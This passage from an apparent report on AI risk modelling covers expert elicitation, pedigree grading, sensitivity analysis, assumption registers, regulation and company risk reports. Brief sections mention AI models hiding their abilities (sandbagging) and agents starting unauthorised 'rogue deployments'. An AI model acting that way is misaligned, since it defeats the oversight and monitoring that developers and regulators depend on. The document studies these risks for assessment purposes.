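One cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline model, and the modellers usually accepted the expert's suggested changes. The modellers acknowledge that a reviewer who receives a finished model may be influenced by its numbers. They tested one reviewer by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities and the written reasons for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test was small, and a reviewer who notices only 37% of false values would still catch all three about one time in twenty. The test also can't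 detect errors that the reviewer shares with the modellers, for instance because they read the same industry reports.

### Grading the evidence

The NUSAP system is a way to grade the evidence behind a number. Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz introduced it in a 1990 book, and the name stands for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, which explains the European Food Safety Authority's approach, describes the first three as the familiar quantitative part: a number, what it counts, and a measure of its error. Assessment is an expert judgement of how reliable the information is, and pedigree describes how people produced it.

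Assessors score a number's pedigree on several criteria, each with a five-point scale. The criteria depend on the type of claim. Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012), in *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, give four for a physical quantity such as a historical temperature:

- how close the thing measured is to the quantity wanted
- the empirical basis, from a large sample of direct measurements down to "crude speculation"
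- the rigour of the method, from the best available practice to none that anyone can discern
- the degree of validation, from a comparison with independent measurements of the same variable to no validation

The table below applies these criteria to the small example, with invented sources and scores from 0 (worst) to 4 (best). The last column repeats each input's share of the variance on the logarithmic scale.

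| Input | Source | Closeness | Empirical basis | Method | Validation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage per success | A dozen insurance claims from similar firms | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 74% |
| Attempts per attacker | One specialist's guess | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 17% |
| Attackers | Gangs named in police reports | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7% |
| Chance of success | 300 staged break-ins at large banks | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2% |

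The variance shares suggest that the modeller should study the damage first, but the pedigree scores suggest that the ranges for the other two inputs may be too narrow. The damage estimate has a wide range because the modeller knows how few claims there are. The number of attempts has a narrower range, a factor of 3 either way, but that range is one person's opinion of how reliable their own guess is. The chance of success has the narrowest range and comes from many careful tests, but they were done at a different kind of firm from the one being modelled.

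Saltelli and colleagues describe a case that began in 2000, when the Health Council of the Netherlands reported a fairly consistent association between childhood leukaemia and living near overhead power lines. The Dutch government asked its public health institute, RIVM, how many cases there would be if the lines were the cause. RIVM estimated 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases a year, in a country with about 110 cases a year. Another team, De Jong and colleagues, later identified 35 assumptions in the calculation, some of which the RIVM report had not stated. A workshop of experts, including some from RIVM, ranked the assumptions by their likely influence on the result, and the most influential ones had the lowest pedigree. The top-ranked assumption was that power lines cause leukaemia at all. The experts thought the most problematic assumptions were those hidden in numbers borrowed from other disciplines,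 such as the relative risks from pooled epidemiological studies, which RIVM had taken as given in its model.

The workshop participants ranked the assumptions by judgement, not by recalculating the model, so they may have rated an assumption as influential partly because they distrusted it. Pedigree scores are also opinions, and modellers who grade their own inputs have a reason to be generous. Adding the scores would let a high score for method offset a total lack of validation. No formula converts a low score into a wider range, so two analysts who agree that an input has a pedigree of 3 out of 16 may still disagree about whether its range should be a factor of 5 or 50.

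### Human experts and simulated ones

When there are no data, modellers usually turn to experts. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists for their ransomware scenario, and nine agreed to take part in a modified Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, discuss them and then estimate again. The experts estimated the value of each input to the scenario, supposing that a particular benchmark task was the hardest the AI could solve. There were ten inputs and five tasks for each, so every expert had to provide 50 sets of estimates in each round. A set consisted of the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, the expert's confidence that the truth lay between the two extremes, and the expert's reasons. Between rounds, the experts met online to discuss their differences, and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) led the discussion.

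Some of the answers show how hard the task was. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same estimate for every task, regardless of difficulty. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they arguably should. The correlation between distance from the average and width of the range varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. For some experts, the width of the range was almost unrelated to how unusual their estimate was. This doesn't prove that anyone was overconfident, because the group's average could be wrong. But these widths determine which inputs appear to matter.

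For comparison, Murray and colleagues put the same questions to their five simulated experts, all played by Claude Sonnet 4.5. They ran only one round because further rounds had not improved the estimates in their trials.

| | Nine human experts | Five simulated experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of success of the attack steps | The benchmark for comparison | Within 6% of the humans on average, never more than 15% away |
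| Attackers, attempts and damage with AI's help | Higher | Up to 70% lower |
| Disagreement within the group | Larger | Smaller |
| Effect of more capable AI on the extremes | Extreme outcomes become more likely | No clear pattern |
| Effect of a harder benchmark task on estimated harm | Rises steadily | Sometimes falls |

The close agreement on probabilities is less reassuring than it looks, because both groups saw the same baseline values and a step that already succeeds 70% of the time can only rise by 30 percentage points. Two groups that both expect AI to help a little cannot differ by much. Their estimates of total harm can still differ widely, even if they agree on every probability. If simulated experts put the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage each 54% below the human figures, the estimated harm is about ten times lower.

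Murray and colleagues suspect that the simulated experts underestimate the total risk. That is a fair reading if the human experts are closer to the truth, but nobody knows whether they are. The methodology paper also points out that when one set of estimates is checked against another, both can be wrong.

The smaller disagreement among the simulated experts might reflect real consensus, but Murray and colleagues think the five characters may be too similar. The same language model plays all of them. If five experts make independent errors of equal size, averaging their answers reduces the variance to 20% of a single answer's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging reduces it only to 84%.

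The falls in estimated harm are odd because the prompts said that the AI could also do every easier task, so its help to attackers should never shrink as the tasks get harder. The language model's estimates may have depended too much on whether the named task resembled the attack step. Murray and colleagues also allow that these estimates may reflect the difficulty of the tasks better than their own ranking did. The human experts saw all the tasks side by side, which may have prompted them to give steadily rising numbers.

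*Scalable Delphi* (2026) tested simulated panels on three cybersecurity benchmarks with known results. The panels' estimates had correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 with those results and improved when the models received more evidence. This is good evidence that language models can tell easy hacking tasks from hard ones. It is weaker evidence that their estimates are the right size, because a panel whose estimates were all 70% too low could still have a correlation of 1. The known results were also benchmark scores, and no comparable data exist for the damage that criminals do with AI.

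In one comparison in *Scalable Delphi*, the simulated panel was closer to a human panel than two human panels were to each other. Similarly, in an earlier SaferAI test, simulated experts closely matched one of two human groups. These results support using language models as a cheap substitute for a human panel, and they also suggest that a human panel's answer depends a good deal on who its members are.

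According to *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, neither training experts in probabilities nor letting them discuss for longer can make up for knowledge that doesn't exist yet, and on highly uncertain or controversial issues there may be too little expertise for any valid judgement. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) accept that expert elicitation may be necessary where historical data are sparse or absent, but they consider its proper use and limits for advanced AI underexplored. AI developers also use expert judgement. Anthropic, for example, surveyed its own staff about its models' abilities.

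Many published estimates combine an expert's judgement with a proxy. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the large survey described earlier, asked 46 specialists and 22 generalist forecasters for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median specialist's estimate was five times higher if AI reached several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems. If an AI system meets these conditions, the forecast immediately rises fivefold, although nobody has learned anything new about who wants to cause an epidemic. The increase is justified only if the specialists were right about how test scores translate into attacks, and there are no cases to check that against.

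### Updating a borrowed value

Nuclear engineers have a routine for improving a generic value with local data. A single plant may have seen too few pump failures to calculate a reliable rate, so analysts start from the rate at many plants and adjust it with the plant's own record. They have to decide how much the generic rate is worth, which they can express as a number of observations:

updated rate = (borrowed rate × its weight + local events) / (its weight + local trials)

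Suppose a modeller borrows a success rate of 5% and gives it the weight of 20 observations, as if 1 of 20 trials had succeeded. The modeller then learns that 4 of 40 local attempts succeeded. The updated rate is 5 out of 60, or 8.3%. If the borrowed rate has the weight of 200 observations, the same local data give 14 out of 240, or 5.8%.

| Weight of the borrowed 5% | With 4 successes in 40 local trials | With 40 successes in 400 local trials |
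|---|---|---|
| 20 observations | 8.3% | 9.8% |
| 200 observations | 5.8% | 8.3% |

In the small example, using the first column would raise the harm calculated from the central values by about two-thirds or about a sixth, depending on the weight. The local rate of 10% doesn't show which weight is right, because a true rate of 5% would still produce 4 or more successes in 40 trials about 14% of the time. With ten times as much local data, the weight matters less.

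The weight given to borrowed data is often an unstated guess. In the small example, the chance of success has a range of 3.3% to 7.5%, which is roughly what 300 trials would justify. The invented source did involve 300 staged break-ins, but at large banks. A modeller who uses that range for small firms assumes that banks and small firms are alike. If the 300 break-ins are worth only 20 observations for small firms, the 90% interval widens to about 0.3% to 15%.

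Updating also needs records of failed trials, which Murray and colleagues could seldom get. These records may also go out of date. For example, forty attempts from last year are poor evidence about attacks that use an AI system released last month.

Local data barely change risk estimates for rare catastrophes. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the risk of such attacks. But if an analyst gives a yearly risk estimate of 0.3% the same weight as a record of one epidemic in 333 years, another 20 years without an epidemic would lower the estimate only to 0.28%.

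### Wider ranges

A modeller with no local data can admit ignorance by widening the range. In the small example, one specialist guessed that each attacker makes 10 attempts a year, give or take a factor of 3. A cautious modeller might change the factor to 20, so that the 90% interval runs from 0.5 to 200 attempts a year.

| | Factor of 3 for attempts | Factor of 20 for attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Median harm | $50 million | $50 million |
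| Mean harm | $188 million | $788 million |
| 90% interval for the harm | $3.4 million to $725 million | $1 million to $2.4 billion |
| Attempts' share of the variance | 17% | 60% |
| Damage's share of the variance | 74% | 36% |
| Value of learning the attempts | $7 million | $17 million |
| Value of learning the damage | $24 million | $8 million |

The modeller has learned nothing about attackers, and the best guess is still 10 attempts. But the mean harm has quadrupled, and the number of attempts has replaced the damage as the dominant assumption. The advice on what to research has also changed, as the last two rows show for the safeguard from earlier, which costs $60 million a year and halves the harm.

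The central objection to ranking assumptions by sensitivity analysis is that the ranking depends on the analyst's ranges, and the ranges of unverified inputs are guesses. If an overconfident expert gives too narrow a range, the input looks unimportant and nobody checks it, while research money goes to inputs for which more modest experts gave wider ranges. This could also affect the model that uses simulated experts. If their ranges are too narrow because the five characters are too alike, the analysis will understate how much of the variance comes from the inputs they estimated.

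The ranking is still useful despite this objection, because the analyst can ask how wrong a range would have to be to change the order. The number of attempts overtakes the damage once its factor exceeds 10, so a critic only needs to judge whether the specialist's guess could be off by more than ten times. The chance of success would also need a factor above 10 to overtake the damage, which means a range from below 0.5% to above 50%. That is proportionally wider than even the 0.3% to 15% that 20 observations would justify. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that damage matters more than the chance of success, but not that it matters more than the number of attempts.

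There is also reason to doubt the higher mean. With a factor of 20, about 57% of the expected harm comes from the 5% of cases in which attackers make more than 200 attempts each, compared with about 16% from the top 5% of cases with a factor of 3. The estimate now depends mostly on whether criminals could ever work at that pace, and nobody asked the specialist about that. Murray and colleagues avoid endless tails by using bounded distributions, but the fixed maximum is then an influential guess.

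### Worst cases and scenarios

Some analysts replace each guess with a pessimistic value so that the result won't be too low. This works for one input, but with several the pessimism compounds. In the small example, the chance that the harm exceeds the product of the four top values, $4.5 billion, is about 0.3%. With nine independent and equally uncertain inputs, the chance would be about one in 2.5 million. A reader who knows only that the modeller made "conservative assumptions" can't tell whether the result is slightly or far too high.

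Compounding also distorts comparisons between threats. If one threat has nine guessed inputs and another has two, pessimistic values exaggerate the first risk far more than the second, and a company may spend its safety budget on the threat with more guesses.

Which value is pessimistic can depend on what is being estimated. Assuming a high chance of success without AI raises the estimate of total harm but lowers the estimate of AI's effect, because AI can add at most 10 percentage points to a step that already succeeds 90% of the time. A modeller who sets the baseline high to be cautious will therefore underestimate how much AI increases the risk.

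Scenarios avoid compounding by using values that would plausibly occur together. One scenario for the small example might be a boom in cybercrime, with 200 attackers who make 20 attempts each and cause $2 million of damage per success. Another might be a police crackdown, with 50 attackers who make 5 attempts each and cause $500,000 of damage per success. If the chance of success stays at 5%, the harm is $400 million in the boom and about $6 million in the crackdown. These combinations are more believable than a random draw that pairs many attackers with worthless targets.

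The results don't include how likely each scenario is, so readers supply their own probabilities, and they may mistake a middle scenario for a forecast just because it is in the middle. Sometimes a rough probability is enough, though. If the boom and the crackdown were the only possibilities, the $60 million safeguard would be worth buying when the boom had more than a 29% chance. Officials who think the two are about equally likely can decide without a more exact figure. Scenarios fail when the future resembles none of them, and calculations based on the scenarios won't reveal that.

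### Watching whether an assumption still holds

An assumption that was right when the modeller made it can become wrong. For example, Murray and colleagues' ransomware model counts only groups that both steal a victim's data and encrypt it, and assumes that 40% of the groups of the right type do both. They mention that the gang Cl0p, which was well known for doing both, increasingly just steals. If other gangs followed Cl0p and the share fell to 20%, the number of groups in the model would fall from about 10 to about 5 and the harm in that scenario would halve, even though the gangs no longer counted would still be extorting money.

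Terje Aven and other risk analysis researchers call the risk that reality departs from an assumption "assumption deviation risk". For each important assumption, the analyst judges how far reality could depart from it, how likely that is, how it would change the result, and how strong the knowledge behind these judgements is. In the Cl0p case, the analyst might give a 30% chance that the share halves within two years, note that the model's estimate would then halve too, and ask a threat-intelligence firm to report the share every few months.

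This approach suits fast-moving subjects, and Murray and colleagues expect that modellers will constantly have to adapt, retire and replace their risk models. It treats a guess as something to keep checking. But it adds guesses about guesses, since nobody knows that the chance is 30%. It also covers only assumptions that somebody has written down. And some assumptions can fail without warning. Modellers can track a share of gangs, but if they assume that an AI system isn't hiding its abilities, monitoring may give the same results whether or not they are right.

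### Are such probabilities too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think none of these repairs is good enough for the most extreme risks. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they distinguish three ways to justify a probability: past frequencies, which insurers use; a well-tested theory, which astronomers use to estimate the chance of an asteroid strike; and personal judgement. AI has never caused an extinction, no past event is similar enough to count as a precedent, and there is no theory from which to calculate the chance. So in their view, the published figures are personal judgements, which look more solid than they are because they are expressed as numbers.

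Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good forecasting record on ordinary questions doesn't show skill at estimating tiny probabilities of unprecedented events. Checking whether a forecaster who says "1%" should have said "0.1%" would take several hundred such forecasts, and nobody will ever score that many forecasts of extinction. Among 300 independent events that each have a 1% chance, about 3 should happen, but there is still a 5% chance that none do.

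They also make the political argument that a government should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They prefer policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and that help even if the risk is negligible.

Their argument is about existential risk, and it applies most directly to estimates like Carlsmith's chain of six premises. It applies less to ransomware, because criminals attack firms every year and later statistics can contradict a forecast. Righetti's estimate for biological attacks falls in between, because there is some history of epidemics but almost none of people causing them on purpose. The ransomware models have some data for the baseline but none for the part that concerns AI, so the step from a benchmark score to more damage is guesswork.

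One reply is that decision-makers can't avoid probabilities by declining to state them. An official who refuses to pay $60 million for a safeguard that halves the harm is acting as if the expected harm were below $120 million. Stating that figure at least lets others object to it. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that acting under uncertainty isn't the same as believing a particular number, and that many sensible measures don't depend on one. That seems right for cheap measures with other benefits, such as reporting security incidents. It helps less with decisions such as whether to delay the release of a powerful AI system, which is expensive if the risk is negligible and clearly justified if it is large.

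Another reply is to publish a range. An estimate of "between 0.1% and 10%" shows how uncertain the value is, but it settles only those decisions that would be the same at both ends. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, especially when people use them to compare different kinds of risk or to allocate resources. A range doesn't prevent this if readers remember only the middle.

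Murray and colleagues defend numerical estimates mainly as a way to find out who is wrong. They would like to publish predictions before uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI. Such studies can only test existing AI systems, and nobody can run one on the state spies in their espionage scenario. Their ransomware prediction, however, could be publicly shown to be wrong. One of their models predicts that once AI can solve every task in BountyBench, the average gang will carry out substantially more attacks that both steal and encrypt data. They expect the rise to be large enough for threat-intelligence firms to notice. If it doesn't appear, at least one of the guesses behind the prediction was wrong. A rise would justify somewhat more trust in the experts' judgments about ransomware, but it would be hard to tell how much of it AI caused, because criminal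 tactics change at the same time.

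## Reporting the assumptions that matter most

Murray and colleagues published the guess behind their prediction about ransomware gangs, so evidence could show that they were wrong. To check an assumption, a reader needs to know exactly what the modeller estimated, where the value came from, how much the result depends on it, and what observation would count against it.

Small omissions can make an assumption impossible to check. Nobody can test "10 attempts per attacker per year" without knowing when an attempt begins, since a gang may scan thousands of firms and then attack only a few. If a modeller gives a range of 3.3 to 30 without explaining it, one reader may take it for a 90% interval and another for the lowest and highest values anyone suggested.

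### An assumption register

An assumption register is a published table that lists a model's key assumptions, the support for each, its influence on the result, and what would test it. The entries below cover two inputs from the small example, and their sources, tests and dates are invented. The decision is whether to buy the safeguard that costs $60 million a year and halves the harm.

| | Damage per success | Attempts per attacker |
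|---|---|---|
| Definition | Average loss to a small firm from one successful attack, in dollars | Attacks per attacker per year, counted from the first try at getting in |
| Median and 90% interval | $1 million ($100,000 to $10 million) | 10 (3.3 to 30) |
| Source | A dozen insurance claims from similar firms | One specialist's guess |
| Grade out of 4 for closeness, empirical basis, method and validation | 3, 2, 3, 2 | 2, 0, 1, 0 |
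| Share of variance (logarithmic scale) | 74% | 17% |
| Switching value | $1.7 million | 8 |
| Narrower range that would reverse the decision | Less than a factor of 5.5 either way | None |
| What would verify it | Several hundred claims from different insurers, plus a survey of losses too small to claim for | A count of attacks, including failed ones, at a random sample of firms |
| Recheck by | December 2027 | March 2027, and after any major AI release |

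The table includes a row on narrower ranges because the width of a range alone can determine whether the safeguard is worthwhile. If the modeller had claimed to know the damage to within a factor of 5.5 instead of 10, with the same median, the mean would be $120 million and the safeguard would only just pay for itself. Narrowing the range for the number of attempts would not have this effect. Even if the modeller knew that there would be exactly 10 attempts, the mean would be $150 million.

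Writing down how to test the guess for attempts per attacker also reveals an easier measurement. Firms can count attacks without knowing who launched them, so they cannot say how many each attacker makes. The model uses the number of attackers and the attempts per attacker only by multiplying them together, so a direct count of total attempts would replace both guesses, which together account for 24% of the variance.

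The STEPS Centre's *Methods Vignettes* recommend getting good data for any input to which the output is very sensitive, or being very clear about the uncertainty if that is impossible. By that rule, damage is the first input to check. The attempts input is in the register mostly because of its poor grades.

Structural assumptions have no range, so they need a different kind of entry. For the assumption that the four inputs are independent, the modeller could record one plausible alternative and its result. For example, a correlation of 0.5 between attackers and damage gives a mean of $252 million and the same decision. For an assumption about scope, such as counting only dollar losses, the entry may just state what is missing and who could estimate it.

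### The nuclear regulator's test

A register with 200 rows would be too long to be useful, but US nuclear regulators have a way to shorten the list. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson et al., 2017) explains how plant operators should handle uncertainty when they ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to approve something based on a risk model. An assumption is "key" only if an alternative to it could push the result up to or past the NRC's limit, so an assumption can be key to one request and irrelevant to another.

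For each assumption, the operator records which part of the model it affects, what approach or value the modellers chose, how that choice affects the model, and whether it is conservative, meaning it overstates the risk. The last item matters because a large overstatement in one part of a model can hide the importance of another part.

The search for key assumptions starts with a quick calculation:

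largest tolerable increase = limit / current estimate

Suppose the estimated frequency of reactor core damage is 3 in 100,000 per year and the limit is 5 in 100,000, so the estimate can rise by a factor of at most 1.7. The operator compares this factor with the risk achievement worth of an event, such as the failure of a particular valve, which is the factor by which the estimate would rise if the event were certain to happen. If the event's worth is below 1.7, no assumption about that event alone can break the limit, and the operator can set it aside. If it is higher, the operator works out the event's switching value, which the guidance calls the "transitional" probability, and asks whether any credible evidence supports a probability that high.

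The same steps work for the earlier invented numbers for Anthropic's Claim 1, about covert capabilities. Expected harm was about 0.74 units with a 5% chance that the claim was false, and 9 units if it was certainly false. With a limit of 10 units, Claim 1 would not be key on its own, because expected harm would stay under the limit even if the claim were certainly false. With a limit of 2 units, the transitional probability is about 20%, so the company would have to show that nobody could credibly put the chance of hidden capabilities that high.

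When one assumption affects several events, the operator cannot add up their separate effects and has to change all the affected events at once and recalculate. Analysts often multiply or divide a doubtful value by 2, 5 or 10. Drouin and colleagues accept this only if the analyst can justify the factor or sets up monitoring to confirm it, and they expect more justification the closer a result is to the limit. The NRC's regulatory guide *RG 1.200, Rev. 3* lets the agency's staff skip an in-depth review of the basic model and concentrate on key assumptions and on problems that peer reviewers have flagged.

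Designers of reactors that do not exist yet have to assume things that they would normally measure, for example that the builders will follow the drawings. The guidance tells them to document the basis for each assumption and to expect the regulator to hold them to it as the design progresses. An AI company assessing a model before release is in a similar position. It could write down how it expects people to use the model and check this against real use a few months later.

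The method is hard to apply to AI for two reasons. It needs a numerical limit, but the company risk reports give ratings in words. It also lets operators skip alternatives to a "consensus model", which is one that has a published basis, has passed peer review and is widely used. No model of AI misuse or misalignment comes close to meeting those criteria. Ziosi and colleagues' survey of open problems in AI risk management left out recording and reporting to keep its scope manageable.

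Drouin and colleagues leave threats that nobody has thought of to safety margins, several layers of defence and monitoring.

### Sensitivity auditing

A nuclear-style review of the small example would probably never question why it counts only dollars, because no alternative value in the table raises that issue. Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2013), in *Sensitivity auditing of mathematical modelling*, have a checklist that would. Its seven rules tell the analyst to:

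1. check whether anyone is using the mathematics for rhetorical effect
2. hunt for assumptions
3. detect inflated or deflated uncertainty
4. find the sensitive assumptions "before these find you"
5. aim for transparency
6. do the right sums
7. explore the whole space of assumptions carefully

The fourth rule is partly practical. Publishing the weakest assumption along with its effect lets a modeller explain it, and a modeller who leaves it for a critic to find may lose the argument about the rest of the model too. The sixth is about whether the model answers the right question. For the cyber models, an auditor might ask whether a government most needs to know the yearly damage from ransomware, or whether it should worry more about one attack that shuts down hospitals.

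Auditing is much less definite than the nuclear method. It has no formula for deciding which assumptions are key and no point at which the search is complete, so two auditors could produce different lists. The two approaches work reasonably well together, though, because an audit can produce the list and the nuclear method can narrow it to the assumptions that could change the decision.

### What the law requires

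Laws on advanced AI require companies to publish or submit risk assessments but ask for little detail about assumptions.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes furthest. It is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For their most advanced models, signatories must send the European Commission's AI Office a report explaining why they consider the risks acceptable. They must name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, which is close to giving a switching value in words. They must also explain their uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other systems. They may express the risk in numbers or in words. Signatories normally need an independent outside evaluation too, with exceptions, for example when a company has looked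 for qualified evaluators and found none. The public gets at most a summary of the report.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish the framework they use to assess catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their assessments and of the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require them to use outside evaluators or to list their assumptions. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

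Readers of a company's risk report may not see how it relates to these duties. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by thresholds, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the term in its ordinary sense, and Anthropic covers the legal definitions in separate compliance documents.

Legal duties could make reports vaguer. Under SB 53, a large developer has to follow the framework it publishes, so a specific promise carries more legal risk than a general one. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi asks whether this is why Anthropic describes the items on its safety roadmap as public goals rather than commitments. Anthropic says it does so because ambitious goals push the company to do more.

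### What company reports contain

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force from July 2026, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, Anthropic must describe the threats and how it chose them, the evidence about its models' abilities and behaviour, its safeguards and how well they work, and anything else that matters to the analysis. It must then assess the remaining risk from each threat and overall, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The policy does not require Anthropic to say which assumptions its risk assessment depends on most or what would test them.

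Such a list may well exist inside the company. Before the chief executive approves a report, Anthropic collects staff comments on weaknesses in the method, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence. The board receives these comments, but the policy includes no commitment to make them public.

The policy contains something like a register for safeguards. Anthropic promises either to keep its practices in line with what a Risk Report describes or to report noteworthy changes. The August 2026 disclosure about the biological-weapons filters is the sort of correction this promise requires. If someone had thought to write down the assumption that the filters check all traffic, it would have been easy to test by comparing the number of conversations the filters had checked with the total.

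Anthropic marks some of the critical evidence. The February and August 2026 reports number their claims, and the August report also has a section on what depends on Claim 1 and another on Anthropic's worry that Claim 1 might be wrong. An outsider can trace nearly every rating to a numbered claim, as the blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) does.

The post also picks out two caveats to Claim 2, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The first is that sandbagging is inherently hard to detect, and the second is that Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of a cybersecurity incident involving Mythos 5 at the UK AI Security Institute. The second caveat has most of what a register entry needs, because it identifies a gap that Anthropic can test by reading the transcripts. To complete the entry, Anthropic would have to give a date and say what finding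 would change the rating.

Admitting a weakness may not change anything if a report doesn't estimate how much the weakness affects its conclusions. The blogger Thezvi complains that Anthropic concedes versions of Thezvi's objections at several points in the August report but reaches the same conclusions anyway. That can be reasonable if the conceded weakness has little effect, but then Anthropic should say how small the effect is.

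Thezvi objects more broadly that, under version 3 of the policy, Anthropic both promises to make a strong argument and decides whether the argument is strong. The blogger expects that a company can always convince itself if a release is important enough. A register would not remove this conflict of interest, but it would make the company commit to specific statements that others can check.

### Words and numbers

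METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents "plausibly" had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. The report's executive summary gives no probability for either conclusion.

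One reader might take "plausibly" to mean 10% and another 60%, which matters to anyone deciding how much to spend on monitoring. The vague wording also makes the verdict hard to score later, because the verdict is consistent with a company finding no rogue deployments or finding three.

There is a case for METR's decision not to give a number. The possible outcomes are new, so an estimate such as 30% would have had no track record behind it, and readers would probably have remembered the number and forgotten the reasons. METR instead organised its evidence into six key facts about means, motive and opportunity, which a critic can dispute one by one. Unlike many numerical estimates, its verdict also applied only to a stated period, February and March 2026. METR said that it expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months, and it tentatively planned to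 repeat the exercise in late 2026.

Words like "likely" cause more trouble when an argument has several steps. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes the argument in Claim 5, that Anthropic would catch a misaligned model in time, as a chain of four steps, each only "likely". If each step has a 90% chance of holding given the ones before it, the whole chain has a 66% chance. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "likely" for probabilities of at least 66%, and at 66% per step the whole chain has only a 19% chance.

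Anthropic may have good evidence that the probability of every step is well above 90%. But four uses of "likely" are consistent with anything from a fairly weak defence to a nearly perfect one, and readers cannot tell which the company means.

Verbal ratings also make it hard to tell how much a risk has changed. In its April 2026 update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic rated the risk as very low, but higher than before. In August it raised the rating to "low". Nobody outside the company can tell which change was larger, or whether together they doubled the risk or raised it a hundredfold.

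The IPCC uses a fixed vocabulary with a published range for each word. Adopting this method in company reports would solve much of this problem without claiming more precision than anyone has. If "very low" meant a yearly chance below 0.1% and "low" meant 0.1% to 1%, critics could at least say which word they would have chosen. However, a company with an estimate near a boundary would have a reason to nudge it across.

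### Favourable ranges and selective reporting

A modeller can nudge an estimate without changing any best guess. In the small example, suppose the company that would have to pay for the safeguard does the modelling. It keeps all four medians, so the median harm is still $50 million, but says it knows the damage to within a factor of 3 instead of 10.

| Uncertainty factor for damage | Median harm | Mean harm | 90% interval | Damage's share of variance |
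|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $50 million | $88 million | $8.7 million to $287 million | 39% |
| 10 | $50 million | $188 million | $3.4 million to $725 million | 74% |
| 100 | $50 million | $3.5 billion | $0.4 million to $6.1 billion | 92% |

With the narrow range, the safeguard no longer appears to be worth $60 million a year. The damage assumption also goes from having the most influence on the result to being tied with the number of attempts, so readers of the sensitivity analysis have less reason to examine it.

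Someone who wants to delay regulation might prefer the widest range. They can leave out its enormous mean, report only the interval, and say that more research is needed because the harm could be below half a million dollars a year. Saltelli and colleagues' third rule covers both tricks. Publishing the median, mean and interval together makes both easier to spot, as does giving a written reason for the width of every influential range.

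Choosing which result to publish is harder to detect. Suppose a team builds five defensible versions of a model, each equally likely to be too high or too low, with independent errors. If the team publishes only the lowest result, that result will be too low about 97% of the time, even though the version that produced it is defensible.

Evaluators can report selectively without bad intentions. In an account of its process, METR says that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim about a company because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It adds that needing good relationships with the companies influenced these judgement calls, and that it stands by its conclusions. Leaving out weak claims is good practice if flattering claims have to meet the same standard.

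The usual remedy, as in clinical trials, is to commit to an analysis before seeing the results. A modeller would publish the formula, the sources for each range, the choice between mean and median, and the limit, and only then run the calculation. The modeller could still change the analysis later, but would have to report the original next to the new one.

AI companies have moved only part of the way. Some of Anthropic's thresholds are fairly definite. For automated research, one condition is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Another is a doubling of the pace of progress, measured against the fastest pace over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. However, the doubling counts only if it is plausible that automation substantially caused it, which people could dispute. Anthropic also says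 it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a threshold has been crossed.

The thresholds can change too. The changelog for Anthropic's policy lists five versions between February and July 2026. According to thezvi, the newer wording for novel biological weapons narrows the test to whether AI can substitute for scarce human experts, leaving out other ways it might help. He accepts that a company must sometimes relax a rule, but wants a much higher bar for doing so when a decision is pending, and thinks companies should sometimes live with a threshold that now seems silly to them. Anthropic publishes its changes, so outsiders can at least compare the versions.

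A fixed analysis can also become outdated. According to Axios, Anthropic is less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". A company that had promised to rely on those tests would report no change, however much the model had improved. The plan therefore has to include a rule for tests that stop working. For instance, the company could agree beforehand that once a model gets nearly every task right, the test no longer counts as evidence of safety, and the rating has to rise unless other evidence, named in advance, supports the old one.

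## Review by outsiders given access to the evidence

A company that writes a rule for worn-out tests also decides whether it has followed the rule. Outsiders can check this properly only if the company shows them evidence that it keeps from the public. METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. In each, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk in question was low or very low but found fault with part of the company's case.

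### How METR grades a claim

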